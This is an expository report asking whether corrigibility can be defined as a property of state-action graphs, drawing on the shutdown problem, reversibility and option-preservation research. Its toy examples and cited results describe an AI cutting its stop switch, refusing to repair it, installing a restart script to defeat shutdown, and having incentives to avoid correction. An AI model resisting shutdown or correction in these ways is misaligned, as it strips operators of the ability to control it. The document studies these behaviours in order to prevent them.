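# Can corrigibility be stated as properties of a graph of states and actions?

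## The question and the graph it is asked about

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept correction or shutdown by its operators without resisting, manipulating them or provoking the intervention. Most work on it concerns incentives, meaning what a system stands to gain or lose when someone tries to shut it down. Another approach is to represent the system's possible futures as a graph, with each situation it could get into as a point and each action as an arrow from one situation to the next. Corrigibility, or some part of it, may be a property of that graph.

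Max H, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked in a 2023 comment under his post *Paying the corrigibility tax* whether any principles of corrigibility could be restated strictly as mathematical properties of a graph of world states and of the actions available at each node. A program that plans by looking ahead builds a tree that branches from the present state to the states that each available action would bring about, then from each of those to further states, and so on. If similar enough world states count as one state, branches that reach the same state join, and the tree becomes this graph. Max H raised the question because an agent can give itself new actions while changing almost nothing else, for instance by writing a program that it can later run.

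### The planning system behind the question

The post borrows its design from an earlier one, *Steering systems*, also from 2023. The system starts with a set of actions. Max H suggests every function in Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser from code, so the system begins with a browser and an internet connection. Three components then do the work:

- A world modeler takes a state and an action, and returns a predicted new state together with a predicted new set of actions.
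- An evaluator gives any state a score. It could be a neural network, a formula or a person.
- A pruning heuristic looks at the actions available in a state and keeps only those worth exploring.

The program scores the current state and stops entirely if the score passes a target. Otherwise it prunes the actions, gets a new state and action set from the world modeler for each remaining action, and repeats the process from each new state. Each node therefore has its own set of actions, which is why the question mentions the actions at each node as well as the graph.

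The pruning heuristic also determines whether to carry out an action or only predict its result. Carrying out actions keeps the predictions from drifting, but some actions are irreversible. A planner that has only predicted a branch can drop it and return to an earlier node. Once it has acted, it can return only if some further action leads back. The graph's edges therefore have to represent changes in the world rather than steps in the planner's own search.

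Max H had already tried to apply AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of corrigibility principles to this system one at a time, with mixed results. He proposed limiting impact by capping the distance between the initial state and the predicted one, but admitted that this did not capture the whole idea of low impact. He left as an exercise the problem of ensuring that operators could switch the system off. Overall, he guessed that corrigibility might be easy enough to add to a practical system, but would make it much less capable (the "tax" of the title). A graph property, if one worked, would be much more exact than most of his proposals.

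This system was a sketch in 2023, but researchers have since built narrower systems like it. In *WebSynthesis*, Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025) combined an agent that proposes actions, a learned model that predicts the next web page and a reward model that scores the result, and ran a tree search over the predicted pages. Different branches repeatedly reached the same page, so they stored each generated page under its web address and reused it when that address came up again. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) goes further and builds a full graph from 2,839 recorded browsing sessions, each a single sequence of pages and actions. Merging the pages that recurred produced what the paper calls a state-action graph, with 7,730 points where the outcomes of several different actions were known.

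One of these two projects identifies a page by its address, and the other by its accessibility tree, a structured text version of its contents. A shopping basket page can keep the same address while its contents change, so the two rules can produce different graphs of the same website. The choice of rule can therefore change which behaviour counts as safe.

Many agents do not build a search tree. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that maintain one from agents that pick one step at a time and discard the alternatives. The question applies to both kinds, because an outside observer can draw the graph of what an agent could do whether or not the agent plans with one.

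### States, paths and policies

A state graph is a set of states joined by directed edges, each labelled with the action that causes the change. The standard formal version comes from model checking, the automatic checking of a system against a specification. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines a structure with three parts: a finite set of states, a relation that lists the possible transitions, and a labelling that gives each state the basic facts true in it. Its edges carry no action names, but adding them is harmless. Every state must have at least one outgoing edge, which may loop back to the same state. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state has an edge to the next.

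Unrolling such a graph from any starting state gives an infinite tree whose branches are the paths. Max H's merging is the reverse operation. The reachable set of a state $s$, written $\text{Reach}(s)$, contains $s$ and every state that some finite sequence of actions leads to from $s$.

The real situation of an AI agent is too detailed to be a node in a graph, so the states must be simplified descriptions of it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the entire transcript of a language-model agent, which can grow without limit, with a few yes/no facts that an engineer picks, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it has already done something irreversible. With $n$ such facts there are at most $2^n$ states. This method assumes that once the facts and the next action are fixed, the rest of the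 transcript gives no further information about which state comes next. If the engineer leaves out a fact that matters, the graph will have the wrong transitions between states.

In a deterministic graph, each action in each state has exactly one result, while in a probabilistic graph it can have several, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. States, actions and these probabilities, usually with a reward, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. We get a state graph from this model by drawing an edge from $s$ to $s'$ whenever some action in $s$ has a nonzero probability of leading to $s'$. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance then gets the same edge as a near-certain one, so no property of the graph alone can distinguish a likely disaster from an unlikely one.

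A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. Baheri and Wei also allow a policy to depend on everything that has happened so far, change over time and randomise, so a language model is a policy under their definition.

Most of the difficulty in Max H's question comes from the distinction between graph and policy. The graph contains every edge the agent could take, and the policy determines which ones it does take. An agent may have a disastrous action available in every state and never choose it. Corrigibility is a disposition, so it seems to be a property of the policy, and a graph without a policy would be neither corrigible nor incorrigible. One can connect the graph and the policy either by using the graph to state a rule about which edges a corrigible policy may take, or by removing edges until every policy on the remaining graph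 behaves acceptably. Baheri and Wei take the second approach with a filter that lists the permitted actions in each state, so a single guarantee can cover any model that runs behind the filter.

### Some path and every path

Ordinary language is sloppy about possibility. "The system can be shut down" might mean that shutdown is possible now, that it will stay possible, or that it is bound to happen. Clarke and colleagues use a notation that keeps these apart. The letter E means "for some path" and A means "for every path". F means "at some point along it" and G means "at every point along it". For a fact $p$:

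- EF $p$: some path leads to a state where $p$ holds.
- AF $p$: every path reaches such a state sooner or later, so $p$ is inevitable.
- AG $p$: $p$ holds in every state on every path.
- EG $p$: on some path, $p$ holds the whole way along.

One can nest these, and the combination that matters most for corrigibility is AG EF $p$, which means that $p$ can still be reached from every reachable state. In terms of reachable sets, AG EF $p$ holds at $s$ if, for every state $t$ in $\text{Reach}(s)$, the set $\text{Reach}(t)$ contains a state where $p$ is true. The lecture slides *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) take a standard example from a textbook, the property that it is always possible to return to the initial state.

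AG EF $p$ is weaker than the demand that $p$ hold infinitely often on every path, a comparison made in course slides from TU Graz (2024). Suppose a graph has two states, $p$ is true only in the second, and the system can either stay in the first or move to the second. AG EF $p$ holds because the second state is always within reach, but $p$ never comes true on the path that stays in the first state forever. AG EF $p$ guarantees only that $p$ stays reachable. It also doesn't specify whose actions make up the path to $p$, which is a large gap when an AI and a human act in the same graph.

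Even a complete list of the system's possible histories would not be enough to check such a property. Farzan's slides illustrate this with two vending machines. After payment, the first machine can still deliver either soda or beer. The second blocks one drink or the other as soon as the coin goes in. Over many purchases, both machines produce the same set of histories: payment then soda, or payment then beer. They differ in which drinks remain possible just after payment, and only the branching structure records that difference. Corrigibility seems to be a property of this kind, because operators care whether they could order a shutdown even in the many histories where they never order one.

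### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the usual reference point, gives a general definition in four parts. A corrigible system at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

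They then narrow the problem to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and acts again. The agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Their five requirements, in plain words, are:

1. Shut down when asked.
2. Do not prevent the request.
3. Do not cause the request, whether by pressing the button or by getting someone else to press it.
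4. Build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, do the task.

Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. The list is still in use, though people dispute parts of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown request, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had worried in 2015 about an agent that finds shutdown too attractive and deliberately causes harm to make its programmers press the button.

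In the original, every item on the list concerns what the utility function gives the agent an incentive to do, which is hard to express as a property of a graph. Suppose the agent gets a payoff $c$ for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues prove that if $c$ is low enough, the agent will accept a worse result on its task to make a press less likely, provided it has some action with that effect. If $c$ is high enough, it will accept a worse result to cause a press. The states, actions and probabilities are the same in both cases. Only the payoff differs, and payoffs are not part of the graph, so no property of the graph alone can express "has no incentive to prevent the request". The nearest substitute is a rule about conduct, such as "takes no action after which a request would fail".

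Soares and colleagues would probably have said that a graph property is not a good enough substitute for a requirement on the agent's goals. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because such a system will search for a way round its limits, and a clever one may find it. A rule on a graph covers only the actions included in the graph, so an agent looking for a loophole would look among the actions left out. However, nobody can currently determine a large language model's goals with much confidence, and Baheri and Wei point out that developers replace these models every few months. A restriction that holds for every policy holds whatever the agent's goals are. Both arguments seem right, so a graph property is worth having but is a poor safeguard on its own.

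### The switch-and-record example

A small example lets us test each candidate property by hand. An AI agent works next to a human who has a stop switch, and there is also a record, such as the only copy of some data. Three yes/no facts describe the situation: the agent is on, the switch is intact, and the record still exists. We write each state as three digits in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are eight combinations, and the starting state is 111.

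The AI can wait, erase the record or cut the switch. It can erase and cut only once each, and it has no way to repair either. The human can press the switch, which turns the agent off if the switch is intact and does nothing if it is not. Once the agent is off, nothing changes any more. Each edge is a step by one of the two, and each action has exactly one result. These are the edges out of the six states that are reachable from the start:

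- **111** (on, switch intact, record kept): wait → 111; erase → 110; cut → 101; press → 011
- **110** (on, switch intact, record erased): wait → 110; cut → 100; press → 010
- **101** (on, switch cut, record kept): wait → 101; erase → 100; press → 101
- **100** (on, switch cut, record erased): wait → 100; press → 100
- **011** (off, switch intact, record kept): wait → 011; press → 011
- **010** (off, switch intact, record erased): wait → 010; press → 010

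In an off state, "wait" means that time passes. The two missing combinations, 001 and 000, have the agent off and the switch cut. No path from the start reaches them, because only pressing an intact switch turns the agent off, and nobody can cut the switch after that.

Now let $p$ be "the agent is off". At the start, EF $p$ is true because one press is enough. AF $p$ is false because the AI can wait forever while the human never presses. AG EF $p$ is also false, because 101 is reachable and no path from it leads to an off state. Deleting the two "cut" edges makes AG EF $p$ true but leaves AF $p$ false. This is roughly what an operator wants, since shutdown remains available but nothing forces it.

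The label "switch intact" turns out to be partly redundant. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines a working off switch by its effect: the switch works in a state exactly when the agent waits, the human orders it off, and the result is a shutdown state. The same test works here. In 111 and 110 a press leads to an off state, and in 101 and 100 it leads nowhere, so for as long as the agent is on, the edges alone show whether the switch is intact. This is some encouragement for Max H's idea, since at least one safety-relevant fact is there in the structure without anyone having to label it. (Nayebi's model is less frozen than this one. After shutdown the agent stays off but the rest of the world goes on changing.)

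The AI has two destructive actions. Erasing the record does permanent damage but leaves the human able to stop the AI, while cutting the switch removes that ability and leaves the record intact. A property that captures corrigibility should rule out cutting the switch but need not rule out erasing the record. A property that treats the two actions alike captures something else, perhaps damage in general.

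Several of the 2015 requirements have no counterpart in these six states. The graph contains no successors for the AI to build and no task for it to do. More seriously, it leaves out manipulation, because none of the three facts concerns what the human believes. If the AI talks the human out of pressing, the system stays in 111, just as it does when a well-informed human sees no reason to press.

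## Reversibility, or whether the starting state can still be reached

People take more care over actions they cannot undo, so reversibility is a natural first candidate for a graph version of corrigibility. An action that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is reversible if some sequence of actions leads from $s'$ back to $s$, that is, if $s$ is in $\text{Reach}(s')$. A state is reversible if some path leads from it back to the starting state. A graph is reversible if every state the system can reach is reversible, which is written AG EF start in temporal logic.

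The graph-wide property, AG EF start, can be stated in two other ways. It holds exactly when any two reachable states can reach each other, since an agent can then always return to the start and set out again from there. Graph theorists say that such states lie in one strongly connected component. The property also holds exactly when every action available in a reachable state is reversible. An agent that can undo each step can undo a whole path by working backwards, so the property can be checked one action at a time.

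The switch-and-record example mostly fails this check. Waiting is reversible because it changes nothing, but no path leads back after "erase", "cut" or "press", so each of the six reachable states is its own component. A rule against irreversible actions would therefore treat erasing the record and cutting the switch alike, although the aim was to distinguish them. It would also count the human's own press of the switch as a violation, because shutdown in this example is permanent.

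### One undo plan or many

Reversibility has a longer history in classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *On Reversing Actions*, asked which sequence of actions would return an agent to the state it was in before it carried out an earlier sequence. Some sequences can be undone in this way, and the rest are "committed choices". The problem differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally does not know the state it must return to. An agent that has overwritten a file may not know what the file contained.

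*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) sets out the exact distinctions. Let $\varphi$ be a formula that picks out a set of states.

- An action is $\varphi$-reversible if, for every state in that set where the action is possible, some sequence of actions leads from the result back to that state. The sequence may be different for each state.
- It is uniformly $\varphi$-reversible if one fixed sequence works for all of those states.
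- It is universally reversible, or universally and uniformly reversible, if the same holds with $\varphi$ covering every state in which the action is possible.

Their example is a truck that drives from A to B on one-way roads. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the detour through C undoes the move wherever the packages are. If no route leads back, the move is irreversible in every state. When the truck can enter only unoccupied places, the detour works only if C is free, so the move is uniformly reversible only for a $\varphi$ that includes "C is free".

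Chrpa and colleagues proved a general version of this for actions whose preconditions mention everything they change. Such an action has an undo plan that works in every state if and only if some undo plan involves only the facts in the action's precondition. A plan that relies on any other fact fails in some state where that fact is different.

The switch-and-record example shows the same thing if we give the AI a repair action. If repair is always possible, one step undoes any cut. But if the AI needs a wiring diagram stored in the record to make the repair, cutting the switch is reversible in 111 and irreversible in 110. Erasing the record doesn't affect the switch, but it makes any later cut permanent. A list that marks each action as reversible or irreversible, without saying in which states, would miss this.

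Operators have good reason to prefer a uniform undo, because they can write the plan down in advance, as they do for restoring a backup, and run it without first working out what state the system is in. Finding out whether an undo exists can take a lot of computation, though, since the usual version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extended the definitions to general rules such as "load a package onto a truck", which cover any number of trucks and packages at once. For these rules, the problem is undecidable if $\varphi$ can be any first-order formula, but decidable once the set of objects is fixed.

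### Exploring without getting stuck

The planning definitions assume a known graph. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) considers an agent that has to discover the graph by moving around. Exploration algorithms typically send the agent towards whatever it has seen least. These algorithms' guarantees assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. A robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift is stuck there.

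Some textbooks define "ergodic" more strictly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition on which a decision process is ergodic only if, under every fixed policy, the states form a single class that the process keeps revisiting. Under this definition the agent will return whatever it does, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's requires only that it could return. A process with this weaker property is usually called communicating. If the agent can always wait, a graph with more than one state never satisfies the strict definition.

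Since certainty of return is too much to ask of most physical systems, Moldovan and Abbeel settled for a high enough probability. The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$, and at some random time $T$ someone recalls it. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

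$$\Pr\big(\text{back at } s_0 \text{ eventually} \,\big|\, \beta,\ \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \pi_r \text{ from } T \text{ on}\big) \ge \delta .$$

The left side is the probability that the agent returns to the starting state after the recall, averaged over the ways the environment might work, the time of the recall and any random events along the way. The graph property AG EF start corresponds roughly to the case where the agent knows the graph and $\delta$ is 1.

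They also rejected three simpler definitions, and two of the reasons bear on whether reversibility can be stated as a graph property. Their counterexample to forbidding states or actions marked as unsafe has two policies that take the same first action and pass through the same state. One keeps a .8 chance of return, while the other is certain to end in a dead end. The policies differ in how often they take the risk. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip through a crowd, which gives it a 99% chance of surviving one trip and about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Once some risk is acceptable, safety is a property of the policy and can't be defined by marking states or edges.

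Moldovan and Abbeel require one return policy that works across the agent's whole belief about which environment it is in, much as a uniform undo plan has to work across a whole set of states. Requiring only that each possible environment have a way back would be too weak. If the way home is up in one environment and left in another, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in, a way back exists but the agent doesn't know what it is. Their remaining counterexample shows the problem with planning on an average of the environments. If a door is always locked in one environment and always open in another, the average is a door that opens half the time, and a planner using that average would expect to get through by trying again.

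Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula, as the question of whether a path home exists. The hardness comes from not knowing which environment is the real one, since finding a path in a single known graph is easy. Their algorithm gets around the problem by enforcing a stricter condition that it can compute:

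1. Replace the many possible environments with their average, and subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. Find the best return policy in this pessimistic model. Its value in each state is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there.
2. Find the outbound policy that explores most, subject to the resulting lower bound on the overall chance of return staying at or above $\delta$.
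3. Take one step, update the belief with what the agent sees, and start again.

In the printed algorithm, each new round takes the current state as the one to return to. When $\delta$ is 1, this makes no difference, because each round's starting state can be reached with certainty from the next round's, all the way back to the original start. With a lower $\delta$, the chance of getting back to the original start can shrink from round to round.

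They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using a height map of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater it could not leave. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover had reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in map uncertainty | Planning time per step |
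|---|---|---|
| .98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| .90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| .70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so every constrained rover learned more than it did. A rover that used the averaged environment without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with the requirement set at .98. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

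These results are good evidence that keeping the starting state reachable can help an agent do its own task. They are weaker evidence about corrigibility, because the definition guarantees only that a return policy exists and assumes that the agent will switch to it when recalled.

### Learning what can be undone

Later methods reduced the computation needed to plan a return or replaced the plan with something learned. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. The agent visits a state only if it can classify the state as safe, reach it, and return from it through other safe states. This method gives similar guarantees with less computation, and the paper also proves that the agent eventually explores everything it can safely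 reach. The same three researchers pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) that Moldovan and Abbeel had given no such guarantee of exploration.

Other researchers have trained agents with a learned reset policy, which returns the agent to its initial state, and some have a human do the resetting. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns which states are irreversible, gets a reward below the normal minimum for being in one, and asks a person to reset the environment when it needs to. The person also labels states from the agent's recent experience as reversible or irreversible. An agent that enters an irreversible state stays among irreversible states until the reset, so a binary search can find the point of entry with few labels. These states are irreversible only for the agent. The person can still reset the environment, so whether a state counts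 as reversible depends on whose actions the graph includes.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes an estimate that takes less computation and needs no model of the environment. After each action, the program checks whether the agent returns within $K$ steps to the state it left. It then moves a stored score for that state and action towards 1 if the agent returned, or towards 0 if it did not. If behaviour is stable, the score converges to the probability that the agent returns within $K$ steps under its current policy. An action that the agent could undo but never undoes gets a score near 0, the same as one that nobody could undo. The method therefore measures a policy more than a graph, which may be an advantage for corrigibility.

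Reversibility also relies on recognising the same state again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) starts from the observation that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge how similar the current state is to earlier ones. If a state includes the time, every action is irreversible, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore before reversibility becomes a useful property.

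### What a supervisor gains from reversibility

The best argument that reversibility serves corrigibility is a theorem in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It concerns a supervisor who does not yet know, or cannot yet express, what the agent should do, but can correct it later. Turner defines "perfect corrigibility" as the supervisor's ability to change the agent's policy to any other policy.

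To measure what a bad start costs, Turner uses proportional regret. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the highest total reward that any policy can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, let $V^{\min}_R(s)$ be the lowest, and let $V^\pi_R(s)$ be what policy $\pi$ gets. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes each step count for a little less than the one before it. The regret is

$$\frac{V^*_R(s)-V^\pi_R(s)}{V^*_R(s)-V^{\min}_R(s)},$$

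which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Without correction, no policy can guarantee less than ½ if any reward function might be the right one. A policy with regret $x$ for some reward function has regret $1-x$ for its negative, and one of those two numbers is at least ½.

Now let the agent follow any policy for $t$ steps, as long as it stays in states from which it can certainly return to the start within $k$ steps. The supervisor then installs the best policy for the true reward function. Turner proves that the worst-case regret is at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$.

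The proof compares this agent with a slower one, which returns to the start before following the best policy. The slower agent does no better, so its regret is an upper bound. From step $t+k$ onwards it loses nothing except the delay, so all its regret comes from the first $t+k$ steps. Repeating the trip out and back forever is itself a policy, so those steps cannot be worse than the same stretch of the worst policy. The regret is therefore at most the share of total value that falls in the first $t+k$ steps, which is $1-\gamma^{t+k}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps before correction and five to get back, the bound is about 14%. Turner also gives a three-state example that reaches the bound exactly.

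Irreversibility can make correction useless in the same setting. Turner describes an environment where the agent must make an irreversible choice on its first move. Every policy there has the maximum worst-case regret, however soon the correction comes.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the supervisor can install any policy, which Turner calls optimistic. It doesn't cover cases where the agent acts to avoid correction or leaves the supervisor's range. The same dissertation proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids being switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly notes that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. So the assumption is most doubtful when the agent has the wrong goal, which is when the supervisor most needs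 to correct it.

Correction must also come soon. With $\gamma$ still at 0.99, a total of 100 steps raises the bound from 14% to 63%, and if the correction never comes, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound falls to zero for any fixed delay, but only because the measure gives no weight to anything that happens before the correction, including harm to people.

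The theorem's requirement that return be certain is also demanding. The Mars rover could not meet it, and a .98 chance of return is not enough. The bound covers every possible reward function, including one that rewards only keeping a particular egg whole, so the agent has to preserve the entire starting state. A supervisor with ordinary preferences could accept many permanent changes without regret.

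The first of these premises matters most for this report's question because it makes corrigibility an assumption of the theorem. Turner shows that reversibility makes an already corrigible agent's early mistakes easy to correct. That is a good reason to want both properties, but it doesn't provide a way to derive corrigibility from reversibility.

### Where the two properties come apart

A graph can be fully reversible while the agent in it is incorrigible. Suppose the switch-and-record example has no "erase" action, the AI can repair the switch, and the human can restart an agent that is off. The reachable states are then 111, 101 and 011, and each can reach the other two, so AG EF start holds. Turner's reachability condition also holds, with a return of one step. An AI that cuts the switch on its first move and never repairs it has done nothing irreversible, but every later press fails,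 so the supervisor can't change the policy.

An agent can also be corrigible while taking irreversible actions. An agent told to make an omelette breaks eggs, and no path leads back to whole ones. If the cook says "stop" after the second egg and the agent puts the third one down, it has fully accepted correction. The four-part definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues does not require an agent to be able to undo its work. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out making an omelette, along with nearly every other task that uses something up.

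Exempting whatever the instructions call for would limit the rule to irreversible side effects, but the rule would then depend on what the human asked for, which is not in the graph. It would also still be a rule about damage, and a corrigible AI can do damage. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is partway through taking over the world. If it is corrigible, it will stop when someone says "please stop", even though it has already done serious harm, some of which may be permanent.

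Changing the target state helps with the omelette. One can require that the agent can always be switched off, written AG EF "off", rather than that it can always get back to the start. Breaking eggs or erasing the record does not violate this requirement, but cutting a switch that nobody can repair does. The AI that refuses to repair its switch still satisfies it, because a path of "repair" and then "press" leads to an off state, even though the AI controls the "repair" step and never takes it.

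## Option sets and why reachable states only shrink

A rule that shutdown must stay reachable protects only one outcome, which someone has to choose in advance. A more general rule, option-set monotonicity, requires each action to leave open every option that was open before. On a state graph, "options" can mean at least three things, and the rule has different consequences under each.

### Three readings of "options"

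The options at a state $s$ could be:

- the actions available there, written $A(s)$;
- the states within $k$ steps, written $\text{Reach}_k(s)$, with $s$ itself included;
- the states at any distance, which is the reachable set $\text{Reach}(s)$.

An action that leads from $s$ to $t$ satisfies monotonicity if the set at $t$ contains everything in the set at $s$. For the first reading this means $A(s) \subseteq A(t)$, and likewise for the other two. Comparing sets by inclusion is stricter than comparing their sizes. For example, an action that removes one option and adds two leaves the agent with more options but violates monotonicity.

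Available actions are the easiest to check and the least informative. In the switch-and-record example, the human can still press the switch after the AI has cut it, so "press" stays on the list of actions even though it no longer does anything. Cutting the switch removes only the action "cut", so a rule that protected the human's available actions would let the AI do it. The set of states one step away does change, because it no longer includes an off state.

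Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used the second reading to train an AI to help another agent, the "leader", without knowing the leader's goal. The AI tries to maximise the number of states that the leader can reach in a fixed number of steps. Counting these states is impractical in large environments, so they tried two substitutes based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. One uses the leader's possible positions after several steps, and the other uses only its next action. On a small grid where the leader moved at random, all three measures were generally higher in open areas and lowest in a dead end. The trained helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. However, maximising the leader's choice led to poor behaviour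 in some cases.

The measure based on the next action assumes that no two actions lead to the same state. That assumption fails in state 101, where "press" and "wait" have the same result. If the human kept pressing as often as before, this measure would not show that the AI had cut the switch.

### Why the full set never grows

Suppose an action leads from $s$ to $t$, and let $u$ be any state in $\text{Reach}(t)$. Some path leads from $t$ to $u$. Putting the action in front of that path gives a path from $s$ to $u$, so $u$ was already in $\text{Reach}(s)$. Therefore

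$$\text{Reach}(t) \subseteq \text{Reach}(s).$$

So no action on a fixed graph can enlarge the full reachable set. If some path leads from $t$ back to $s$, the same argument along that path gives $\text{Reach}(s) \subseteq \text{Reach}(t)$, so the two sets are equal. Conversely, if they are equal, then $s$ is in $\text{Reach}(t)$, because every state belongs to its own reachable set. The full set therefore stays the same exactly when the action is reversible, and an irreversible action removes at least $s$ from it.

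Monotonicity over all reachable states is therefore equivalent to reversibility and has the same faults. On a finite graph, the same actions pass whether we compare the sets by size or by inclusion. The states reachable after an action are a subset of those reachable before it, so the two sets can be the same size only if they are identical.

The $k$-step sets can grow, but only by adding states the agent could already reach. By the same argument, $\text{Reach}_k(t) \subseteq \text{Reach}_{k+1}(s)$, so any state that the action brings within $k$ steps was at most $k+1$ steps away before.

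$k$-step monotonicity by inclusion is at least as strict as reversibility. For a move from $s$ to $t$, it requires every state within $k$ steps of $s$, including $s$ itself, to be within $k$ steps of $t$. With $k=3$, a robot in a long corridor can reach seven positions, its own and three on each side. If it moves one place to the right, it can still reach seven, but the leftmost of the original seven is now four steps away. The rule forbids the move even though the robot can step straight back. With a step limit, comparing the sizes of the reachable sets makes more sense.

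There are several ways to turn option preservation into a requirement that really differs from reversibility:

- Set a step limit and count states, as Franzmeyer and colleagues do.
- Set a cost limit, and include only the states that the agent can reach for a given amount of money, energy or time. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, connected flexibility with decisions to hold liquid assets. Someone with cash and someone with a house of the same value may eventually be able to get the same things, but the person with cash can get most of them more cheaply.
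- Change the baseline, for instance to the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. If a vase is already falling, catching it preserves more than the baseline does. Relative reachability, a penalty for side effects, can use this comparison.
- Give each state a weight. The total weight of the full reachable set still cannot grow if no weight is negative, but losing a state of zero weight costs nothing.
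- Count only what one actor can bring about. Another actor's move can then enlarge the set, because it may lead somewhere that the first actor could not go alone.

All of these need information that the graph alone doesn't contain, such as a weight for each edge or a label for who takes each action.

### The program that adds an action

An observation by Max H seems to contradict the theorem. An AI that writes a program in Replit, an online code editor, changes only a few kilobytes on Replit's servers, but it can now run the program.

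The AI's options grow on the first reading, and they can grow on the second. Suppose that writing the program takes 50 browser actions and running it takes one. With a limit of 20 steps, the program's results come into range only after 31 of the 50 actions. With a limit of 51 or more, they are in range from the start. The full reachable set always contained them, because the AI could always write the program and then run it. This set stays the same if the AI can delete the program without leaving a trace. Otherwise it shrinks slightly, since the AI can no longer get back to the state in which nobody had written the program.

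All of this assumes that the graph already contains the program. An accurate world modeler in Max H's system would include it. A less accurate one might discover the new action only once the program exists, and then have to add edges to its graph. The model's reachable set would grow because the model was corrected, not because more had become possible. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of growth, which should probably worry an operator more.

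A corrigible agent should arguably avoid gaining options as well as losing them. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of how economists measure freedom, Foster (2010) points out that the value of a larger menu depends on who chooses from it. If a mortal enemy picks for you, extra items can only hurt. For the operator, the AI's options are a menu from which the AI picks. If their goals are opposed, each new option is either irrelevant or lets the AI do more harm.

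Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming an enemy. In their model, something picks from the menu at random, with unknown probabilities. Someone who dislikes uncertainty is then worse off when the menu gains an item they can't evaluate. Operators are often in this position with a program they haven't read.

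An AI that seeks options for itself also has a reason to avoid shutdown. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that being able to reach many future states is one of the most general subgoals, useful for almost any final goal. They count self-preservation as part of this subgoal, since an agent in an absorbing state (one it cannot leave) can reach no other state.

A blanket ban on new options would rule out ordinary, useful actions. Saving a file or opening a door can add an option, and a new program may be exactly what the user asked for. New options matter for corrigibility when they affect whether a human can correct the AI, and counting them doesn't measure this. A script that restarts the AI whenever someone turns it off adds one action, and so does a script that renames photos. Plain option preservation would even favour the restart script, because pressing the off button no longer makes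 any states unreachable if the AI can always come back on.

### Counting states in the example

Here are the sizes of the three kinds of option set in the switch-and-record example, with both actors' moves included.

| State | Available actions | States within one step | All reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (111) | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Record erased (110) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Switch cut (101) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
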